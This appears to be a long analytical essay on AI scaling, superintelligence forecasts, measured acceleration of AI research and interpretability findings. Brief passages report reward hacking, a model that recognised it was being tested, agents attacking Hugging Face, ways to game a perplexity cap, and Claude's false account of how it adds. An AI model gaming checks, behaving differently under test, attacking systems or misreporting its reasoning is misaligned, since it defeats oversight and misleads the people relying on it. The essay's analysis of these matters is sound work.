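The newest evidence makes it less clear what "scale" means in Pachocki's claim. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often much less. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has become the main source of growth in capabilities, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run. But according to 机器之心, Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

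Anthropic's recent models are strong evidence against Pachocki's claim if he means that progress comes from ever larger final training runs. He may instead mean that companies with more compute find more of the important algorithms. That correlation holds up well, but compute may not be the cause, because a company that can afford the most compute can also hire the most researchers. A good test would give equally able teams different amounts of compute and compare what they discover, but nobody has done this at close to the necessary scale.

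### Perplexity as a limit on AI

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses partly to propose that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure. They think limits are necessary even if alignment succeeds, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control"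 (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Perplexity summarizes broad ability in one number, and it doesn't reach a maximum score as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it may give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but argues that it would make a poor limit on its own. Loss and ability don't always match in the table, and a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse without hurting their products, for example by changing how training ends or adding other training objectives, because customers don't pay for low loss. To make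 a capability score look worse, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie about it.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of how a perplexity limit could be gamed. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur. They expect auditors to notice anything so crude, and they support a limit because it would slow progress somewhat. However, they think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If Ivanov's estimate also holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

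Kaplan also warns that a cap would push companies towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. If one of Anthropic's thousands of training tasks has a badly designed reward, intense training on it can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan therefore wants to keep loss as an early warning but combine it with capability scores after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working within the companies would test unreleased models.

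Nothing in this exchange measures how human a model is. Low loss means that a model predicts human writing well, but it could do that without thinking like a human, just as a detective can predict a murderer without thinking like one. Capability scores count right answers, regardless of how the model reached them.

The curves don't measure values either. A base model reduces its loss by predicting both kind and cruel characters accurately, whichever post-training later selects. To argue that better pretraining makes models easier to align, Kaplan had to use scores from a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Four Claude models post-trained at the same time scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 (lower is better), and those built on more capable base models scored better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. The model with the best score, Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to recognise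 that it was being tested.

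## What popular forecasts of superintelligence assume besides scale

Loss curves alone can't give a date for superintelligence, so forecasters who give one have to add assumptions about things like how good future algorithms will be and whether AI will do its own research. Most start with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people. Definitions of AGI and the forecast dates both vary a lot.

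### Counting orders of magnitude

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that is one of the most widely read forecasts. In the first essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by the end of 2027.

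Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" measures progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He estimates that the compute used to train the best models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2 times, and that better algorithms add about as much again. From GPT-4 to the end of 2027, he expected two to three orders of magnitude from compute and about two from algorithms. His best guess for the total was five, a 100,000-fold increase in "effective compute", which combines the two. Compute alone supplies a factor of only 100 to 1,000.

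Aschenbrenner also relies on what he calls unhobbling, meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. These include letting it reason before it answers, giving it a memory, and letting it operate a computer. In METR's tests, GPT-4's base model completed 5% of the agent tasks, while versions with better post-training and tools completed nearly 40%.

He admits that scaling pretraining would not be enough. Meta had already trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a standard archive of the web holds only about 30 trillion without duplicates. Training on the same text again helps for a while, but hardly at all after about 16 repetitions. Without a new method, he writes, "we'd plateau". That method would resemble the second stage of AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

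### Research that speeds itself up

Aschenbrenner turns to superintelligence in the next essay, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. Once AI can do AI research, a company could run perhaps 100 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred human ones. He expects this million-fold increase in effort to make algorithms improve only about ten times faster, because the researchers would have to share a limited supply of computers for their experiments. At the current rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a tenfold speedup would produce five orders of magnitude of improvement in a year, about the same as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

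He considers experimental compute the most serious bottleneck. He also passes on an objection from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading companies, which would be odd if extra researchers sped up progress so much.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating on existing hardware. That depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so research effort rises too. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. Suppose the first takes six months. If *r* is 2, the next two take about 4.2 and 3 months, but if *r* is 0.5, they take 12 and 24. We can't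 get *r* from a scaling law, because a scaling law keeps the method fixed and varies the compute.

### Three other cases

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which Scott Alexander helped to write, is a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company trains a model, Agent-1, with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 200 times as many as GPT-4, and uses it mainly for AI research. The scenario tracks how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 1.5 means that researchers with AI make as much algorithmic progress in a week as they would in a week and a half without it. Because *AI 2027* attributes only about half of AI progress to algorithms, this speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.25. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 by January 2027, and by the end of that year its AIs surpass all humans at everything.

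*AI 2027* extrapolates existing trends as far as 2026 and warns that its uncertainty grows substantially after that. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested reading the forecast as "an 80th percentile fast scenario".

Sam Altman made OpenAI's case in three short essays in 2025. In *Reflections*, he was confident that the company knew how to build AGI, and thought the first AI agents might join the workforce that year. *Three Observations* proposed that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected systems that could produce new insights to arrive in 2026, and thought capable robots might follow in 2027. He also described the help that AI already gave researchers as a larval form of self-improvement.

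Yudkowsky and Soares give no date for superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they don't claim that today's methods will reach it without new ideas. In the book's main story, the makers of an AI called Sable use new methods as well as a great many chips. Unlike its predecessors, Sable has a long-term memory, thinks better the more machines it runs on at once, and reasons in strings of numbers instead of English.

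| | More compute | Better algorithms | Tools and agents | AI that speeds up AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 100 to 1,000 times GPT-4's by the end of 2027 | About 100 times more efficient, plus a way round the shortage of text | Memory, long reasoning and use of a computer | Needed for superintelligence within about a year of AGI |
| *AI 2027* | 200 times GPT-4's for Agent-1 | About half of all progress | Agents for coding and research | Drives everything that happens in 2027 |
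| Altman | Each tenfold increase adds the same amount of intelligence | Reasoning models and falling prices | Agents in the workforce from 2025 | Begun, in a weak form |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No set amount | Probably some new insight | Part of the story, not of the argument | Likely, but not required |

### If developers scaled only pretraining

Aschenbrenner writes that scaling pretraining alone would run out of text and leave us with chatbots that "might still be as big of a deal as the internet". His forecast of AGI by 2027 also depends on unhobbling, and he was right about how much it would matter. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model three months after the essay, and most of the company's gains over the next year came without better pretraining.

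How quickly superintelligence follows AGI depends on how much automated research speeds up progress. Aschenbrenner thinks steady progress might produce superintelligence without that speedup, four or eight years after AGI, but the dates in *AI 2027* depend on it. If AI didn't speed up research at all (a multiplier of 1), OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, would still have useful agents in 2027, but going from a good research engineer to a system better than everyone at everything would take far longer than a year.

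If intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, as Altman claims, a company that wants the same improvement every year has to multiply its resources by the same factor every year. That gives steady progress for as long as investors keep paying, not the singularity in his title. To get acceleration, he also has to assume that AI will improve itself.

The main claim of Yudkowsky and Soares is that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill us, however its builders got there. Because this claim is conditional, it does not depend on scaling producing superintelligence, and their book is no evidence that scaling will.

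### How the dated claims turned out

The *AI 2027* forecasters have graded their own predictions several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would have put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters later raised the figure to about 75%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. The scenario was right that early 2026 would be about automated coding. Its prediction that China's government would start merging the country's AI companies into one project in mid-2026 was wrong.

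*AI 2027* also seems to have been wrong about compute. McCandlish gave a limit of 10²⁶ operations for most of 2026's Claude models, which is a fortieth of Agent-1's budget. Progress at Anthropic, at least, came close to the predicted pace without the training runs that were supposed to drive it. This supports forecasters who stress algorithms and counts against treating *AI 2027*'s record as a vindication of scale.

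*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks three of Aschenbrenner's predictions as on track, including the growth of effective compute and the surge in investment. It marks as wrong his prediction that openly available models would fall behind as companies guarded their secrets, since Chinese open models were only three to six months behind. The prediction about AI researchers was still open. The verdicts are the judgments of one person, who runs a website that tracks these predictions and did much of the research with Claude, but the criteria for changing them are public.

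The agents Altman predicted arrived on time but were not much use as employees in 2025. His prediction about new insights was more accurate, since AI solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics in 2026.

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions by AI researchers, company leaders and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even in *AI 2027*, the leading company earned only $38 billion a year in September, when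 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader who took "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. The forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and employment by now were right, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about what AI can do and still be right about how fast it changes the economy.

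### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

The premise about automated research was speculative in 2024, but there is now some evidence for it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, staff and computing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

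The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the data come from tasks with clear correct answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more compute for experiments as AI made them more productive. In his model, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles research compute to keep up, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46%. With this correction, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's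 acceleration below half. If he is right, compute matters a great deal, but the compute that matters is used for thousands of experiments, not for the final training run.

The *AI 2027* forecasters mostly accepted METR's figures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of their scenario. Under their own model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

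One report, whose central number could be 1.4, has therefore moved the forecasters' predictions by a year or more. They have other arguments, including trends in how much of Anthropic's research is automated, but several of these rely on employees' reports of their own productivity. The failure of the forecasters' model is also a reason to trust its next output less.

### The case against scaling

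Several prominent sceptics of scaling still expect superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling had lasted from about 2020 to 2025 and that AI was returning to an age of research. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. His main complaint was that models generalize far worse than people, doing brilliantly on tests but then fixing one bug in a program by bringing back the previous one. He still expected a system that learns like a person within 5 to 20 years.

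Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay that people often cite in favour of scaling. It argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. But in 2025 Sutton told Patel that language models are the wrong kind of general method, because they imitate people instead of pursuing goals and learning from what happens. Today's models do learn from results during reinforcement learning, but they mostly stop learning after release. *AI 2027* implicitly treats learning after release as important, since OpenBrain's second model never finishes training and gets new parameters every day.

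Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a system needs a model of the physical world, learned largely from video, to plan as an animal does. He also argues that long outputs are bound to go wrong. If each token has a probability *e* of being a fatal mistake, the chance that *n* tokens contain none is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at one in a thousand, a 10,000-token answer would succeed less than once in 20,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but reasoning models detect and correct many of their mistakes, so few tokens are fatal. These models now often reach the right answer in far longer outputs. His argument about physical planning is harder to judge from their results in software and mathematics.

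Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has predicted for years that neural networks would stall without the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. Todd recounts that when the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt suggested in July 2025 that AI would soon make major mathematical discoveries, Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy". Marcus was badly wrong about that, but his argument about why the systems work is better. Many of them run code and use other programs that follow exact rules. He counts such hybrids as support for his view, and they are at least not pure language models.

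In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI would transform the economy slowly, and that people would have time to keep control of it. They separate inventing a method from building products on it, and both from getting organizations to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. The lack of large effects on GDP and employment so far fits their view well. Their argument is weakest inside AI companies, where the inventors and the users are the same people and a new tool can spread in an afternoon.

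In November 2026, a report from Stanford's hundred-year study of AI found that scaling is hitting limits, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026). Nine days later, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts think superintelligence could arrive in 2027, because AI is speeding up research. Both could be true, since a company whose larger training runs bring smaller gains has more reason to use AI to find better algorithms.

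### Who gains from the forecasts

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that talk of superintelligence, whether hopeful or frightened, is a form of marketing. A chief executive who warns that the company's product may soon outthink humanity is also telling investors that it is valuable. The warning draws attention away from the harm AI does now, and it may help the biggest companies if governments respond with rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund that bets on AI.

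A financial motive is a reason to check the forecasts, but it can't show that they are false. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, and we run a trial to find out whether it does. Forecasters' motives also differ. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban superintelligence, and Kokotajlo was willing to lose his OpenAI shares rather than promise not to criticize the company. Some sceptics have a financial motive too. Sutskever and LeCun both run companies built on the idea that the big laboratories are missing something.

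The companies' recent behaviour doesn't fit the simplest version of the argument, that their leaders inflate forecasts to attract investors. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work on frontier models after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Unlike a warning, a pause costs the company money. Inflated forecasts should also have missed by a wide margin, but Todd found that the leaders' forecasts were only a little too early. Suspicion about financial motives is more useful for judging particular numbers, such as employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, which deserve less trust than a measurement by somebody who doesn't own the company's shares.

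### What the surveys asked

People who doubt scaling often cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, as Voss (2026) notes in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. Because the question was about current approaches, Sutskever could have agreed with the majority while building a company to create superintelligence. Aschenbrenner could also have agreed if he took "current approaches" to mean pretraining. The result is good evidence that researchers thought new ideas were necessary, but we can infer little from it about how soon they expected AGI.

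The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast for when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For every *occupation*, it was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. About one in seven of those invited took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, declined because he thought many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction.

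Experts also have a poor record of predicting dates. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, answered a more carefully worded question in April and May 2026. The question defined AGI as a system that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone grade the AGI 2027 forecast?") that the median date was 2050. Lee contrasts this forecast with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining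 it. LEAP's date is far later than those given by Lifland and colleagues. But the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report, and its earlier forecasts of benchmark scores were much too low.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced models. This doesn't update the AAAI's 76% figure, because a researcher can doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still think the companies should slow down. But it does make it harder to cite researchers' doubts about scaling as a sign that they aren't worried.

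### What the systems of 2026 can do at work

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This sixteenfold rise in about a year is hard to reconcile with the view in 2025 that agents had stalled. But the index covers self-contained projects with a clear brief, and the best agent still fails on most of them.

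That same month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important finding, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. These are weaknesses in judgment, which a superhuman AI researcher would need most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in METR's latest review of the evidence, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

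Neither result isolates the effect of scale. Fable 5.2 and its rivals combine pretraining with heavy reinforcement learning, long reasoning and software tools, and all of these changed between the two runs of the Remote Labor Index.

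## Studies of the computations inside models

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a network to try to find out how an agent does its work, which the Remote Labor Index doesn't measure. They have better access to a network than any neuroscientist has to a brain, because they can record every number in it while it runs, change any of them, and run the same input again. Their main difficulty is working out what the numbers mean.

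### Probes, features and interventions

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the input. Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello, has eight layers, each with 512 activations per token.

A probe is a simple formula that estimates some quantity from the activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model keeps track of a planet's distance from its sun. They record the activations *h* on many examples where they know the distance *q*, and choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* that make the total error

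Σ (*w* · *h* + *b* − *q*)²

as small as possible. Then they try the formula on new examples. They usually report *R*², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average.

A probe only finds what researchers think to look for. Other methods split the activations into parts without deciding beforehand what the parts should be. Single neurons don't work well as the parts, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activations as a sum,

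*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where each *d* is a fixed pattern, or feature, and nearly all of the strengths *f* are zero on any one token. To label a feature, they read the passages on which it is strongest. If these are all about Texas, they label it "Texas".

In an intervention, researchers change a feature while the model runs and check whether the output changes as the feature's label predicts. For example, if strengthening the "California" feature and suppressing the "Texas" one changes an answer from Austin to Sacramento, the features must affect the answer. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because a probe shows that information is present but not that the network uses it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, add that if several different descriptions of a situation can be read from the same activations, a probe can't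 show which of them the model relies on.

### A board learned from lists of moves

According to the text-predictor view, a model trained only on linguistic form has no model of what the forms refer to. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested a small version of this claim with Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap. The model, Othello-GPT, was trained on lists of moves, with one token for each square a player can choose. The lists did not describe the rules or the board, and there are far too many possible games to memorize.

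The model learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, and probes could recover the colour of the disc on each square from its activations. The researchers then edited the activations as if one disc had changed colour. The model's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the edited board. This happened even with boards that no real game could have led to, so a stored list of past games couldn't explain it.

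At first the model seemed to encode the board in a complicated way, because linear probes like the one for the planet's distance did badly at telling black discs from white ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that researchers had been testing for the wrong quantity, because linear probes worked well at telling whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. Representing the board this way makes sense for a model that has to predict both players' moves.

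Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. They matched the models' internal features to the Othello board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned similar features.

Othello-GPT is a problem for Bender and Koller's octopus argument, which was supposed to hold for any amount of text. The model received the moves as pure form, yet it developed a usable representation of the board. Bender could reply that a list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, while ordinary writing describes the world much less completely.

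### Inside a working chatbot

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features and diagrammed which features influenced which others on a given prompt. They treated each diagram as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on the original model.

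In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which looks like a memorized association between the two words. The model was therefore both reasoning in two steps and using the kind of shortcut a sceptic would expect.

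The rhyming experiment is harder to explain by word associations. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word and then pick a rhyme. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that led naturally to "habit". When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the new line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. The same intervention on any token other than the line break in the original poem had no effect.

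The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the approximate copy of the model lacked the relevant features. Still, one clear case is enough to refute the claim that a next-token predictor can't look beyond the next token. The result also fits Scott Alexander's distinction between what a model is trained to do and how it does it, since a model that has already chosen "rabbit" can better predict the words leading up to it.

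Lindsey's team also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Most of the important features were the same in all three languages, and separate features controlled the language of the answer. When the team replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. However, the team had to set the features to about six times their natural strength, which put the network in a state it would not normally reach. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its features between languages than a smaller model did. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the difference is in the direction expected under the human-derived view.

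### Words the model doesn't say

The strongest newer result is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic's researchers published in July. They wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may never write down. To do this, they calculated how a tiny change to the activations *h* in a middle layer would alter the activations in the last layer, from which the model chooses its words. They averaged this over many positions in a thousand passages:

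*J* = average of ∂*h*ₗₐₛₜ / ∂*h*.

*J* is a table of derivatives, which mathematicians call a Jacobian, averaged across contexts to remove effects that occur in only one. Multiplying the model's activations by *J* estimates which words those activations make the model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. As it did so, the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "consciousness". In other tests, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and identified the function of a protein from its sequence.

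When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently and make simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations undid most of the improvement. These results suggest that the model also reasons with the concepts it can report.

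This is good evidence against the text-predictor view, and some evidence that part of a model's reasoning uses concepts people would recognise. But the lens finds only concepts for which the model's vocabulary has a single token, so it can't find a concept that no human language has a word for. Most of the model's features also lie outside this small set. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the rest of the processing to the way your brain adjusts your posture while you read. The lens can't rule out that the concepts in that larger part are quite alien.

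### Accurate orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues have the best evidence that a model can predict something extremely well without learning the law behind it. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would go next. On new solar systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999.

They then trained the model a little further to predict the force on a planet. According to Newton, this is

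*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. A model that had been using this law should have learned the new task from a few examples. When the researchers gave it the true forces for 1% of the positions in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly.

In a larger experiment, the researchers took the model's force predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each set. The program found a different formula each time. Three of the five formulas didn't include distance, and one made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The program found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came instead from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

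The model probably wasn't using those strange formulas, since such a program will find some formula even if the errors have no pattern. But the comparison shows that the program would have found Newton's law if the model had applied it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relies on task-specific heuristics that don't carry over to new tasks. Similarly, a commuter who has memorized a bus timetable can predict when buses will arrive without knowing anything about the roads, but can't work out how a bridge closure will change their routes.

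The results were similar in Othello. Models trained to output the whole board often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The models had kept track of a lot of the board, enough to do what their training rewarded. A transformer that had learned to predict moves could then learn to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch, although predicting legal moves never requires counting discs.

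*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with gravity to how Vafa's team had set up the training. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. An untrained model has no information about which intervals are close together, so it has to learn the map of space from scratch. When Liu and colleagues probed the trained model for this map, they got an *R*² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points, and without accurate positions the model can't calculate a planet's distance from the sun.

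Liu and colleagues trained new models on the coordinates themselves, adding random noise to make the models robust to their own errors. The result depended on how many past positions a model could use. With 100, probes recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, probes recovered the force with an *R*² of about 0.999 and the ellipse less well. Two recent positions are enough to apply Newton's laws but contain little information about the whole curve.

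The models with the longer history made more accurate predictions. They had in effect rediscovered Kepler's description of orbits, which came before Newton's, so what they learned was not alien. However, these findings rest on probes, so they show that the information was present in the models, not that the models used it.

Together, the two studies suggest that training produces whatever internal model is easiest to learn and good enough for the task. This may be a real representation of the world, as in Othello-GPT, but it needn't be the one a physicist would choose, and we can't tell from high accuracy which kind has been learned. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same argument to values in their point about brittle substitutes for harmlessness.

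Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which had been trained on plenty of text about Newton. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten of the corresponding forces, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The test shows that these 2025 models didn't recognise a law that they had learned and could have stated.

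### How Claude adds 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does something else when it answers without writing out any steps:

1. One group of features estimates the size of the answer. It treats the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, and gets a sum near 92.
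2. At the same time, another group looks only at the last digits. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".
3. Later features combine the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The model never carries a 1. Its rough estimate only has to be within five of the right answer, because the last digit then determines the exact number. If the estimate were too far off, the answer should be wrong by exactly ten, such as 85 or 105 instead of 95. A student who makes an error in the last column is usually wrong by a different amount.

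The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. Its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This description was false, though not necessarily deceptive. The model learned to explain addition from people's explanations and to add from training that rewarded the right digits, and neither process required the explanation to match the method.

The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as academic references. To get the year of a volume of the journal *Polymer*, you add the volume number to 1959, and the feature helped the model predict 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had learned a reusable piece of arithmetic that it could apply without an addition sign, which makes it hard to argue that it had merely memorized sums.

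Claude's method of addition is alien compared with the schoolbook method, though parts of it are familiar, since people also memorize the sums of single digits and estimate the size of an answer. It isn't inscrutable, because the researchers could describe the steps and correctly predict what would happen if they changed one. Anyone who had relied on the model's own account would have wrongly thought its reasoning was entirely human.

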